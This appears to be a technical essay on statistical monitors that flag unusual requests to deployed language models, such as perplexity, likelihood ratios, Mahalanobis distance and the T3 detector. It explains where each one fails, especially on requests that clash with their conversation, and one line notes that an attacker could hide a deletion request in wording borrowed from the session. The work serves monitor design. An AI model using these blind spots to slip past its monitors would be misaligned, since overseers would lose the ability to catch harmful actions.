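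Scoring text in windows doesn't help much if the strange passage is fluent. "Delete the old records and confirm when done" contains no rare words or odd grammar. Even if the monitor has read the billing session and assigns "Delete" a high surprisal of 8 nats, a ten-token window whose other tokens average 2 nats has a perplexity of only 13.5. Many ordinary sentences contain one word that surprising. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google likewise expect perplexity filters to catch only text made of random tokens, because readable text causes no significant spikes in perplexity.

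### Oddballness

Some tokens are improbable only because the model had many reasonable options. *Oddballness* (Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz, 2024) compares this to a deal in bridge. Every deal has a probability of about one in $5 \times 10^{28}$, but no deal is surprising, because all the others were just as unlikely. Similarly, any village name is improbable after "I was born in", but that doesn't make it a likely mistake. Between "New" and "City", however, almost any word except "York" is a likely mistake.

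Their score adds up how much more probable each alternative was than the token that appeared:

$$\xi(p_i) = \sum_j \max(0,\; p_j - p_i)$$

If three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, the first has an oddballness of 0 because no other token is more likely. The second scores $0.7 - 0.25 = 0.45$, and the third scores $(0.7 - 0.05) + (0.25 - 0.05) = 0.85$. Any token with a probability above one half scores 0, and so does every token when all are equally likely.

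Graliński and colleagues tested oddballness on finding grammatical errors in essays by language learners. They measured F0.5, which combines precision (the share of flagged words that are wrong) and recall, giving more weight to precision. On English essays with GPT2-XL, flagging improbable tokens scored 38.9 and oddballness scored 40.5. With the larger Mistral 7B, oddballness scored higher in all five languages tested, for instance 46.6 compared with 41.9 in Czech. Its best thresholds also varied less between datasets, from 0.79 to 0.95, while the best probability thresholds ranged from 0.00006 to 0.003. This makes it useful for an operator with no labelled anomalies to tune on. Still, oddballness is a modest improvement to a weak method, since a detector trained specifically on such errors scored 72.9 on the English essays.

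It is harder to say whether oddballness would help with context-dependent mismatches. It should reduce false alarms on invoice numbers, but the model also has many options for the first word of a new message. If "Delete" has a probability of 0.1% there, its surprisal is 6.9 nats. Its oddballness is about 0.9 if the model assigned 90% probability to some other word, and 0 if it assigned equal probability to a thousand words. Real conversations are probably closer to the second case, where oddballness would be low for the one token that might have revealed the mismatch.

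### The ratio of two models' likelihoods

Perplexity also mixes up text that is hard to predict in general with text that is unusual for a particular application. A patient's rambling complaint may be typical of billing sessions and still have a high perplexity. To separate the two, a monitor can compare two models. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, divide the likelihood of a text under a pretrained base model by its likelihood under the same model after fine-tuning on in-distribution text:

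$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(x)}$$

A high value means fine-tuning on the application's data barely raised the text's likelihood, or lowered it, so the monitor flags the text.

The statistical justification is that, when both the in-distribution and the OOD distribution are known, the best possible test compares the probabilities they give to the input. Operators don't know the OOD distribution, so Zhang and colleagues use the base model in its place, assuming that anomalies will at least be ordinary human language. Flagging low likelihood alone amounts to assuming that anomalies are random strings of characters. Many operators already have both models, but the monitor must run the text through each.

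In one experiment the in-distribution texts were long posts from internet newsgroups and the OOD texts were short sentences from film reviews. Likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.008 with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, so it nearly always ranked the film reviews as more ordinary. The ratio had an AUROC of 1.000. The failure is mostly due to length. A likelihood is a product of probabilities, so a ten-token sentence at 2 nats per token has a likelihood of $e^{-20}$ and a 300-token post has $e^{-600}$. (Perplexity divides by the number of tokens and avoids most of this effect, so the 0.008 says little against perplexity.)

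Results were weaker on CLINC150, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant in which the OOD requests more closely resemble the ordinary ones. The ratio had an AUROC of 0.917, and likelihood alone had 0.821. An older method based on Mahalanobis distance, which also used the labels of the 150 kinds of request, had 0.982.

The ratio can also perform worse than likelihood alone. On spam text messages, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.960 and the ratio 0.866. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because spammers deliberately misspell words to get past filters. The misspelled text is unlikely under both models, so the ratio cancels out the low likelihood that makes it suspicious. On the Enron email collection, the ratio did better, with an AUROC of 0.991 against 0.721 for likelihood.

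Short requests are another difficulty, and a more worrying one for input monitors. Zhang and colleagues tried to detect general-knowledge questions put to MetaMath, a model fine-tuned on mathematics problems. The ratio for the question alone had AUROCs of 0.21 and 0.13 on two sets of such questions, much worse than guessing. Scoring the fine-tuned model's answer helped, because the model answers unfamiliar questions badly. When asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, it worked out that 30 of the 50 states have them and answered 30. The ratio for the answer alone raised the two AUROCs to 0.64 and 0.61, and the ratio for the answer given the question raised them to 0.74 and 0.75. But with a model fine-tuned on legal text, the ratio for the answer given the question had AUROCs between 0.005 and 0.39 on the three sets tried. An operator would have to know which version works for which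 model, and a monitor that scores the answer cannot check the request before the model acts on it.

For the hospital, the deletion request would probably get a high ratio if the model were fine-tuned only on billing requests. If the model were instead fine-tuned on pooled requests without their conversations, the ratio would probably be low in both sessions.

### Mahalanobis distance

Representation scores use one representation per request, often the average over its tokens or the one at the last token. The monitor collects these for the reference data and computes their average $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new request with representation $z$ is

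$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

Suppose that representations had only two numbers, both with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that they usually move together, with a correlation of 0.9. Then

$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = \frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2 - 1.8\, z_1 z_2}{0.19}$$

The points $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(1.5, -1.5)$ are both 2.1 units from the centre in a straight line, and each coordinate is only 1.5 standard deviations from its average. The first point has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2.4, and the second has one of 45. If the reference data follow a normal distribution, about 31% of ordinary points are farther out than the first, and practically none are as far out as the second.

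This is encouraging for detecting mismatches, because the second point combines two ordinary values that rarely occur together. If one number represented the session's topic and the other represented what the request asks for, a deletion request in a billing session would look like the second point, even with pooled reference data. But real representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and there is no guarantee that any direction in them represents either fact, or that such directions would stand out from the others.

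A single centre also works badly for pooled data. If billing and maintenance requests form two separate clusters, their average lies in the gap between them. A request at that average gets a distance of zero although no reference request is nearby. If the data have labels, the monitor can compute a centre for each class and take the smallest distance. Another option is nearest-neighbour distance, the distance from the new request to its $k$-th closest reference request. It requires no assumptions about the shape of the data and is large for a request in the gap, but the monitor has to store the reference representations and search them for every request.

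Relative Mahalanobis distance addresses a different weakness. A request may be far from the reference data for reasons that have nothing to do with the application, such as odd punctuation. The monitor therefore computes a second distance, to the centre of a large and varied background collection, and subtracts it:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \mathrm{MD}_{\text{ref}}(z) - \mathrm{MD}_{\text{background}}(z)$$

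If the background and reference data are normally distributed, this equals, up to an additive constant, twice the logarithm of the ratio of the background's probability density to the reference data's. It is a likelihood ratio like the one Zhang and colleagues use, but computed on representations instead of text.

### From Ren and colleagues to larger models

The case for using these distances instead of perplexity goes back to *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022). A conditional language model produces an output from a given input, such as a summary from an article. Ren, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a summarization model on BBC news, then gave it articles from other publishers, Reddit stories and chat dialogues. They measured the perplexity of the model's own summary, and used C4, a large sample of web text,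 as the background collection for the relative distance. The table gives AUROC for telling each kind of text from BBC articles.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 other news outlets | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis, article | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, article | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
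| Mahalanobis, summary | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, summary | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Perplexity did worse than chance on CNN and Daily Mail articles, because the model's summaries of them had lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles. One reason may be that the model sometimes produced stock phrases. For CNN articles, it often produced the summary "All images are copyrighted", which is useless but could easily have a low perplexity. Perplexity was still a reasonable guide to the quality of summaries of BBC articles, so the problem is using it on text from other sources.

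Out-of-distribution scores can miss text from a new domain if it uses the training data's vocabulary. In the translation experiments, relative Mahalanobis distance on the input had an AUROC of at least 0.79 on eight of nine test sets, but only 0.389 on legal text. Perplexity and the other scores Ren and colleagues tried did little better on the legal set, which had the highest word overlap with the training data of any test set.

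*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on larger models, using the last token's representation in LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and no fine-tuning. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of at least 0.991 with every model when the OOD texts came from a different kind of dataset. It did worse on banking requests to a virtual assistant, where the researchers treated half the kinds of request as ordinary and the other half as OOD, so that asking for a transfer might be ordinary and asking for a balance OOD. The AUROC was 0.896 with the smallest model and 0.951 with the largest. Thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary requests also accepted 57% of OOD requests with the smallest model and 26% with the largest. Confidence and energy had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.83 on the same requests.

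These results suggest that distance scores work better than logit scores, and larger models better than smaller ones. But a balance enquiry is worded differently from a transfer request, so a detector could tell the two apart without relating either one to its conversation.

### Trust The Typical

Ganguly and colleagues built T3, the most elaborate of these detectors, which uses no harmful examples in training. In many dimensions, ordinary points don't gather at the centre. With 1,024 independent dimensions of standard deviation 1, nearly all points lie in a thin shell about 32 units from it. An input at the exact centre would be very unusual, yet Mahalanobis distance gives it the lowest possible score. T3 therefore checks whether a prompt's surroundings are typical.

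First, three text encoders each turn the prompt into an embedding scaled to length one. Encoders trained in different ways may detect different oddities.

Next, T3 computes four measures for each embedding, using balls that reach from a prompt to its $k$-th nearest neighbour:

- precision is 1 if the new prompt falls inside the ball of at least one safe reference prompt, and 0 otherwise;
- density counts how many reference prompts' balls contain the new prompt, and rescales the count;
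- recall is the share of reference prompts inside the new prompt's own ball, whose size depends on the other prompts under test;
- coverage is 1 if that ball contains any reference prompt at all.

Precision and recall do not have their usual meanings for detectors here. Each prompt ends up with twelve numbers. Finally, T3 fits a density model to the numbers from safe prompts only. This model is either a mixture of normal distributions or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the safe data. Prompts that are unlikely under this model get a high score.

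The paper defines FPR@95 as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but its numbers do not fit this definition. In a test with 600 toxic and 1,500 safe prompts, one version of T3 has an FPR@95 of 22.17%, which matches 133 of the 600 toxic prompts but no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. In another test, with 46 attacks and 250 safe prompts, the value of 4.35% matches two of the 46 attacks. The figures are almost certainly shares of harmful prompts missed at a threshold that flags 5% of safe ones. If so, the 92% to 100% reported for the energy score on the same benchmarks is also a share of harmful prompts missed, which is just as bad as flagging that share of safe ones.

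With that correction, the support vector version of T3 did as follows:

| Test set | AUROC | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.994 | 2% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 0.968 | 17% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 0.958 | 17% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 45% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.759 | 68% |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 88% |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 88% |

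T3 is very good at recognising toxic text. On OffensEval it missed 2%, compared with 52% for Perspective API, a commercial toxicity service. The paper's comparison is a little generous to T3, because it treats the guard model DuoGuard, which missed 75%, as the best competitor on OffensEval, although its own table shows that Perspective API did better. Perspective API also slightly beat T3 on Civil Comments. On the last three test sets in the table, T3 missed most harmful prompts even with 5% of safe traffic flagged, a higher false-alarm rate than many operators would accept.

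Simpler distances did far worse in the same experiments. On AdvBench, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.425 and Mahalanobis distance 0.272, so both tended to rank harmful instructions as more ordinary than harmless ones. Short, plainly worded instructions probably lie near the middle of the reference data whatever they ask for. The relative Mahalanobis baseline also did badly, but this was hardly a fair test. Ganguly and colleagues used a random subset of the safe data as the reference and the full safe data as the background, so the two distances were nearly the same and their difference was mostly noise.

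These tests provide only a little evidence about context-dependent mismatches. T3 embeds the prompt by itself in these tests, so it could not distinguish the hospital's two sessions. The safe and harmful prompts also come from different datasets, which differ in topic and style as well as harm. T3 had an AUROC above 0.995 on harmful prompts about programming, but the safe prompts were general-purpose, so harmless programming questions might have scored just as high. Feng and colleagues' monitor made this kind of mistake with harmless Swahili text.

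Another problem is that T3's accuracy depends partly on the other prompts being tested. With precision and density alone, it missed between 21% and 35% of harmful prompts on four test sets. Adding recall and coverage, which both depend on those other prompts, reduced this to under 2%. The tests contained hundreds or thousands of harmful prompts that resemble one another. When a toxic prompt is surrounded by other toxic prompts, its ball is small and contains no safe reference prompts, which makes it easy to recognise.

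A single strange request in ordinary traffic has no similar requests nearby, so its ball must grow until it reaches $k$ ordinary requests. Because the reference data come from the same source as those requests, the ball will also contain about the usual share of reference data. With 1,000 requests under test and $k = 5$, that share is about 0.5% wherever the strange request lies. Recall therefore looks normal, and coverage usually does too. T3 would have to rely on its two weaker measures for the rare cases that an operator hopes to catch.

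The most relevant experiment used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the better of two replies. Ganguly and colleagues treated the chosen replies as in-distribution and the rejected ones as OOD. The two often differ by a few words, and which one is better depends on context. T3 and all the other methods had AUROCs of about 0.5. The researchers attribute this to the data, because the chosen replies also contain plenty of profanity. That explanation is fair for toxicity detection, but pooled hospital traffic has the same property, since it contains the deletion request many times.

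By contrast, T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 on 46 jailbreaks that disguise harmful requests as students' questions. This shows that T3 can sometimes detect harmful requests written in a harmless tone. However, all 46 prompts came from one rewriting method, so T3 may have detected a shared style.

### Missing information and drowned-out information

A distance-based score can fail because the representation doesn't contain the relevant difference, or because the representation contains it but the distance gives it too little weight. Li and colleagues call the first problem indistinguishable features and the second irrelevant features, and measured both on image classifiers.

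To test for indistinguishable features, the researchers trained an "oracle", a linear classifier given labelled examples of both in-distribution and OOD representations. No real monitor has such labels, so they argue that if the oracle can't separate the two groups, no method based on these representations will. In one small example, they trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require it to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. When they showed it dogs, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. Larger models retain more information, but the gains come slowly with size. With ImageNet as the in-distribution data and a difficult set of unfamiliar objects as OOD, the oracle's AUROC was still more than five percentage points short of perfect on the largest model they tried.

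To measure the effect of irrelevant features, they reduced the representations to between 32 and 256 directions before computing Mahalanobis distance, using the number that worked best on the OOD data being tested. This raised AUROC by over ten percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, one of the two kinds of network they tested, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. So the representations often contained the information needed for detection, but irrelevant directions obscured it when the distance was computed. Choosing directions without the OOD data is hard, because those that worked best for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. Relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions, but it gave little or no improvement on the transformers.

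Li and colleagues also object in principle to using likelihood. A model of the in-distribution data estimates $p(x)$, while the operator wants to know how probable it is that $x$ is OOD, which depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \mathrm{OOD})/p(x)$. The numerator is unknown, and a better estimate of the denominator need not improve the ranking. When they made a model of ImageNet representations less accurate by replacing its covariance with a simpler one, detection steadily improved. This is a good reason not to expect better language models to improve detection automatically. The objection applies less to the likelihood ratio, which uses the base model to supply a numerator, though that model is only a guess at what the anomalies will be like.

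The oracle experiment uses a linear classifier, which can only separate groups with a flat boundary, a limit that its authors understate. If OOD points sat in a gap between clusters of ordinary points, the classifier might fail where nearest-neighbour distance succeeds, so the oracle's error isn't a lower bound on every method's error.

The main problem may also be different for language models than for image classifiers. A network that sorts pictures into three classes can discard everything else, but a model that predicts the next token benefits from keeping track of what the conversation is about. Ren and colleagues' experiment offers some support for this. As well as computing distances, they trained a linear classifier to tell BBC articles from general web text and used its output as a score. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.651 for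 Mahalanobis distance on the same representations. News articles in the web text may have helped the classifier, but the representations clearly contained the difference between publishers, and Mahalanobis distance mostly failed to detect it. The distance could likewise miss a deletion request in the hospital's billing session even if the representations contain the information needed to detect it.

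## Why a request that clashes with its context can receive an ordinary score

Suppose half of the hospital's sessions are for maintenance and half are for billing. "Delete the old records and confirm when done" makes up 2% of the requests in maintenance sessions and 0.002% of those in billing sessions. (In practice, 2% is far too high for any one sentence.) The request, at about 1% of all traffic, and billing sessions are both common, but they rarely occur together. A monitor that measures only how common the request is, or only how common the session is, will give the mismatch an ordinary score even if it measures perfectly.

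### Surprise with and without the session

Let $r$ be the request and $c$ the session it arrives in. Over all the traffic, the probability of the deletion request is

$$p(r) = 0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.00002 = 0.01001$$

which is a surprise of $-\log 0.01001 \approx 4.6$ nats. A monitor that receives only the request computes 4.6 nats in both sessions. A monitor that knows the session can use $p(r \mid c)$ instead, and gets a conditional surprise of 3.9 nats in maintenance and 10.8 in billing.

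An operator might hope to get the same result from two simpler monitors, one for requests and one for sessions, by adding their scores. In this example the session's surprise is 0.7 nats either way, so the total is 5.3 nats both times. Better monitors wouldn't help. Let $a(r)$ be any score for the request by itself and $b(c)$ any score for the session by itself. Now consider a second request, a question about an invoice, which is ordinary in billing and odd in maintenance. Adding up the scores of the two ordinary pairs gives

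$$[a(\text{delete}) + b(\text{maintenance})] + [a(\text{invoice}) + b(\text{billing})]$$

and adding up the scores of the two odd pairs gives

$$[a(\text{delete}) + b(\text{billing})] + [a(\text{invoice}) + b(\text{maintenance})]$$

The two ordinary pairs and the two odd pairs have the same total score, because both totals contain the same four numbers. If a threshold $t$ accepts both ordinary pairs, their total is at most $2t$, and if it flags both odd pairs, their total is more than $2t$. Since the totals are equal, no threshold can accept both ordinary pairs and flag both odd pairs.

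Flagging a case whenever at least one monitor raises an alarm doesn't work either. If both ordinary pairs pass, each request and each session passes on its own, so the odd pairs pass too.

This argument does not apply to perplexity computed over the whole conversation, because a language model predicts each token from everything before it. But perplexity averages over all the tokens, so a few surprising ones have little effect on the score when there are many ordinary ones.

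### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more or less often two things occur together than they would if they were unrelated:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(r, c) = \log\frac{p(r, c)}{p(r)\,p(c)} = \log\frac{p(r \mid c)}{p(r)}$$

The PMI between the deletion request and a billing session is $\log(0.00002/0.01001) \approx -6.2$, which means the pair occurs about 500 times less often than it would if requests were assigned to sessions at random. For the same request in a maintenance session, the PMI is 0.7.

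PMI is exactly what the sum of two separate scores leaves out, because

$$-\log p(r, c) = -\log p(r) - \log p(c) - \mathrm{PMI}(r, c)$$

The mismatched pair has a surprise of $4.6 + 0.7 + 6.2 = 11.5$ nats, but the separate scores account for only 5.3 of them.

PMI is also better than conditional surprise at separating requests that clash with their context from requests that are only rare. Suppose 0.002% of billing sessions and no maintenance sessions contain a question about an obscure tax form. Nothing is wrong with that question, but its conditional surprise is 10.8 nats, the same as the deletion request's. Its PMI is +0.7. PMI depends less on wording, too. If people phrase the deletion request in a thousand equally likely ways, each phrasing has 6.9 more nats of surprise in every session, but its PMI is still −6.2.

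PMI can't flag a request that is equally strange in every session, because the request's PMI is zero. An operator would still need another score for it. PMI also depends on the mix of traffic. If 99% of sessions were for billing, the PMI of the mismatch would be only −2.4, although deletion requests would be just as rare in billing sessions as before. The probabilities are also hard to estimate, because a request that appears in one of 50,000 billing sessions will probably be absent from a sample of several thousand, along with many harmless requests that are just as rare.

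The monitor could get estimates from a language model by running it on the request twice, with and without the conversation, and comparing the log-probabilities. The log-probability without the conversation would reflect the model's training text more than the hospital's traffic, but it might be good enough.

Some evidence suggests that language models' probabilities reflect how familiar words fit together. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) tested 7-billion-parameter models from three families on pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". When the swap made the event impossible, the models gave the sensible sentence a higher probability in 93% to 97% of pairs. When the swap made the event unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny", they did so in only 71% to 82%. A deletion request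 in a billing session is unlikely but not impossible, so the lower range is probably the better guide.

Even this result overstates how well a monitor would do, because each comparison was between two versions of one sentence, which cancels out most differences in length and word frequency. A monitor compares a single version with a fixed threshold, so those differences affect its result. In a second experiment, Kauf and colleagues put sentences in short contexts, and the context mostly shifted the probabilities in the expected direction.

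### Two inputs at the same point

Monitors that score representations have a related limitation. *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Stricker and Rambach, 2026) proves it for images such as a runner on a track and the same runner on a highway. Let $g(a, c)$ be the input that shows subject $a$ in context $c$, and let $h(a, c)$ be the correct label, 1 for a mismatch and 0 otherwise. A detector $f$ computes a representation $\phi(x)$ of the input $x$ and applies a decision rule $\psi$ to it, so $f(x) = \psi(\phi(x))$.

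**Proposition 1.** If $\phi(g(a,c)) = \phi(g(a,c'))$ but $h(a,c) \neq h(a,c')$, then $f$ cannot be correct on both inputs.

*Proof.* The rule $\psi$ receives the same representation both times, so it gives the same answer. The correct answers, $h(a,c)$ and $h(a,c')$, are different, so $\psi$ is wrong at least once.

The result holds for every representation and decision rule, regardless of the network's size. It also holds for randomized detectors, which would flag the two inputs with equal probability. Over a set of such pairs, a detector's recall would equal its false positive rate.

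A monitor that receives only the eight words of the deletion request satisfies the premise exactly, because its input is the same in both sessions. The operator can still flag every deletion request, but with the figures above, that would cause 1,000 false alarms for every mismatch caught.

If the monitor also reads the session, the premise becomes an empirical claim about a particular model, which the proof does not support. Mishra and colleagues argue that CLIP nearly satisfies the premise, because its training rewards recognising the subject and so suppresses information about the setting. But they then treat nearby representations as identical and conclude that no classifier could tell them apart. This doesn't follow, because a classifier's boundary can pass between two distinct points however close they are.

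Their results also suggest that CLIP's representations of the inputs are close together but not identical. On their real photographs, unmodified CLIP had an AUROC of 0.412. If the representations encoded only the subject, and each subject were equally common in normal and abnormal settings, the AUROC should have been about 0.5.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that a correct detector must represent subject and context separately, as their own system does. The proposition doesn't require separate representations, because any representation that differs between the two inputs avoids the problem. Separate representations aren't sufficient either, since a detector that judges subject and context separately and adds up the results will fail for the reason given earlier.

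A score reduces an input to one number, so very different inputs can have the same score. Countless sets of logits produce a confidence of 84%, and all the points on an ellipsoid around the reference data have the same Mahalanobis distance. If a request gets the same score in two sessions, no threshold on that score can separate the two cases, even when the model's internal representations of them are far apart.

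### Whether language models merge different conversations

The premise almost never holds exactly for a language model's internal representation. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for essentially all settings of the model's weights, different prompts have different representations at the last token, which has access to the whole prompt.

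The proof uses the squared distance between the representations of two fixed prompts. This distance is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different representations. They then show that, with probability one, gradient descent doesn't move the weights into the set where the distance is zero. A deletion request after a billing session and the same request after a maintenance session are different prompts, so their representations differ.

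The proof assumes exact real numbers, but actual models round theirs, so Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts on several models. They found no two prompts with the same representation. The closest pair at the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 units apart, and compressing the weights to four or eight bits did not make any representations identical. They also reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error from GPT-2 Small's representations at every position. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise treats it as settled that a unique answer exists for GPT-2 and considers computing it efficiently the hard part.

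*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an argument that, under the same idealised assumptions, any two prompts also produce different next-token probability distributions. Confidence and entropy can still miss a request that clashes with its context, because each reduces tens of thousands of logits to one number.

Nikolaou and colleagues are right, in the exact sense, that the information isn't missing when a probe fails, but their theorem doesn't establish how far apart the representations are. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that the representations of a sequence and the same sequence with its last token repeated get arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, assuming that information about position fades with distance. At about 50 repeated digits, the representations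 of such pairs in Gemma 7B were nearly as close as the model's number format allows. When the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a row of ones that ended in a zero, it began to answer "one" at about 300 digits.

Hospital conversations don't resemble strings of repeated ones. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this form of collapse is a special case, and Barbero and colleagues found that adding a comma after every third digit was enough to keep the representations distinct.

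*TIDE* (2026) uses more natural text, 150 template sentences that differ by one token. In a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters, their representations stayed close through most layers and separated only in the last few. For numbers, they remained close even at the last layer. This could matter if an account number is the only clue to a mismatch. But a billing session differs from a maintenance session in hundreds of tokens, so a model probably represents the two very differently.

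### Testing for near-collapse with a probe

Judging whether a mismatch can be detected from the distance between two representations requires knowing how much ordinary requests vary in the same direction. Suppose that representations have 1,024 independent dimensions, that ordinary requests follow a normal distribution, and that a mismatch shifts the representation by three standard deviations along one direction. A probe that has learned this direction from labelled mismatches has an AUROC of 0.98. Mahalanobis distance, which gives every direction equal weight after scaling, has an AUROC of only 0.56, because ordinary squared distances average 1,024 with a standard deviation of 45, and the shift raises the average by only 9.

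If the representations had nearly collapsed, with a shift of only a tenth of a standard deviation, the probe's AUROC would fall to 0.53 and that of Mahalanobis distance to 0.50. An operator could therefore use a probe as Li and colleagues used their oracle. If the probe fails as well as Mahalanobis distance, the representations may have nearly collapsed.

*You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity* (2025) takes a similar approach to individual tokens. It trains classifiers on each layer to test whether similar tokens remain separable, and its plots show that they often overlap in the deeper layers of a LLaMA model.

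A probe for mismatches needs balanced training data. Each request has to appear equally often in sessions where it fits and in sessions where it doesn't, and each session has to be paired equally often with requests that fit and requests that clash. Otherwise the probe can learn, for example, that deletion requests are suspicious in every session.

Balanced data also create a problem for a linear probe, which adds up contributions from different directions. If some directions encode the request and others encode the session, the probe will fail for the same reason that adding separate scores does, even though all the information is there. A small nonlinear network can combine the two. The operator should then test it on combinations of request and session absent from its training data, because it could succeed on the training pairs by memorising them.

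### Background shift and semantic shift

Arora, Huang and He (2021) made the best-known comparison of these scores on text, in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. They divide the features of a text into semantic features, which help to predict its label, and background features, which don't. In a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, words such as "best" are semantic features and words such as "movie" are background features. A switch from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift. A semantic shift occurs when, for example, a flight-booking system receives a request that belongs to none of its classes, such as one for meal vouchers.

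They expected confidence to miss background shifts. If the background $\phi_b$ is independent of the semantic features $\phi_s$ and the label $y$, it cancels out of the classifier's prediction:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_s(x) \mid y)\, p(y)$$

Perplexity depends on both the background of a text and the few words that determine its label, so it should change with the background but be less sensitive to those words.

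Arora and colleagues tested this on 14 pairs of datasets. They measured confidence with a RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on the in-distribution data, and perplexity with GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same text. Both models are small by current standards, with 110 and 117 million parameters. Perplexity had the higher AUROC on 11 of the 12 background pairs, often by a wide margin. With short film reviews as the in-distribution data and Yelp business reviews as OOD, its AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.575 for confidence. Confidence had the higher AUROC on both semantic pairs, with 0.789 compared with 0.602 on news categories and 0.888 compared with 0.754 on Wikipedia topics.

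Two pairs are a small sample, and the Wikipedia result depends on the measure. Perplexity did better there when the researchers compared false alarms at 95% recall. The background results also don't mean that confidence was wrong, since the film-review classifier was slightly more accurate on Yelp reviews than on its own test data.

### Familiar words in a misleading relation

The same paper also reports results that are closer to context-dependent mismatches. Researchers build challenge datasets to expose the shortcuts models take, often by putting familiar words into a relation that misleads the models. Seven of the eight challenge datasets in this experiment use the format of MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence implies another. The last column of the table gives the AUROC of a simple word-count classifier that Arora and colleagues trained on labelled examples of both kinds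 of data.

| Test set | What makes it different | Perplexity | Confidence | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited film reviews | Small edits reverse the verdict | 0.535 | 0.637 | 0.775 |
| HANS | The sentences share most words, but the first doesn't imply the second | 0.983 | 0.550 | 1.000 |
| Antonym | The sentences overlap heavily but contain opposites | 0.045 | 0.553 | 0.973 |
| Numerical reasoning | The answer depends on quantities | 0.275 | 0.758 | 0.997 |
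| Negation | The second sentence ends "and false is not true" | 0.445 | 0.605 | 0.999 |
| Word overlap | The second sentence ends "and true is true" | 0.424 | 0.617 | 0.998 |
| Length mismatch | The first sentence ends with "and true is true" five times | 0.196 | 0.516 | 1.000 |
| Spelling errors | One word is misspelt | 0.439 | 0.577 | 0.984 |

On most of these sets, using a classifier's confidence to detect out-of-distribution inputs is close to guessing. Arora and colleagues attribute this to features that predicted the label in training but no longer do. For example, in MultiNLI, shared words are a good sign that one sentence implies the other. A classifier that relies on shared words will be confident about a HANS item for the wrong reason.

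Perplexity does very well on HANS, probably because the HANS sentences come from a small number of templates. It does worse than guessing on six of the other seven sets, and on the antonym set it ranks the challenge item as more ordinary in about 95% of comparisons.

The second sentence of an antonym item repeats most of the first, and repeated text is easy to predict. An attacker might exploit this against the hospital by hiding a deletion request that reuses the wording of the billing conversation.

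These tests only partly represent requests that clash with their context. Word counts alone identify seven of the eight sets almost perfectly, so the vocabulary of those sets is unusual even if no single word is. In pooled hospital traffic, the words of the deletion request would not set it apart. The edited film reviews come closest to this situation because they are the hardest set for word counts, and neither score does well on them. But a film review with a reversed verdict is still a sensible film review, so it isn't obvious that a monitor should flag it.

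The categories of semantic and background shift do not cover a mismatch between a request and its context. For simplicity, Arora and colleagues assume that $p(x) = p(\phi_s(x))\,p(\phi_b(x))$, so semantic and background features are independent and the PMI between them is always zero. If the request is the semantic part and the session is the background, a deletion request in a billing session shifts neither. Arora and colleagues say that the failures on challenge data call for a more explicit definition of OOD text.

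### Later tests on text

In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023), Chen, Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on four background and four semantic benchmarks and added distance scores. The table gives average AUROC.

| Score | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.655 | 0.778 |
| Perplexity | 0.743 | 0.610 |
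| Mahalanobis, before fine-tuning | 0.933 | 0.742 |
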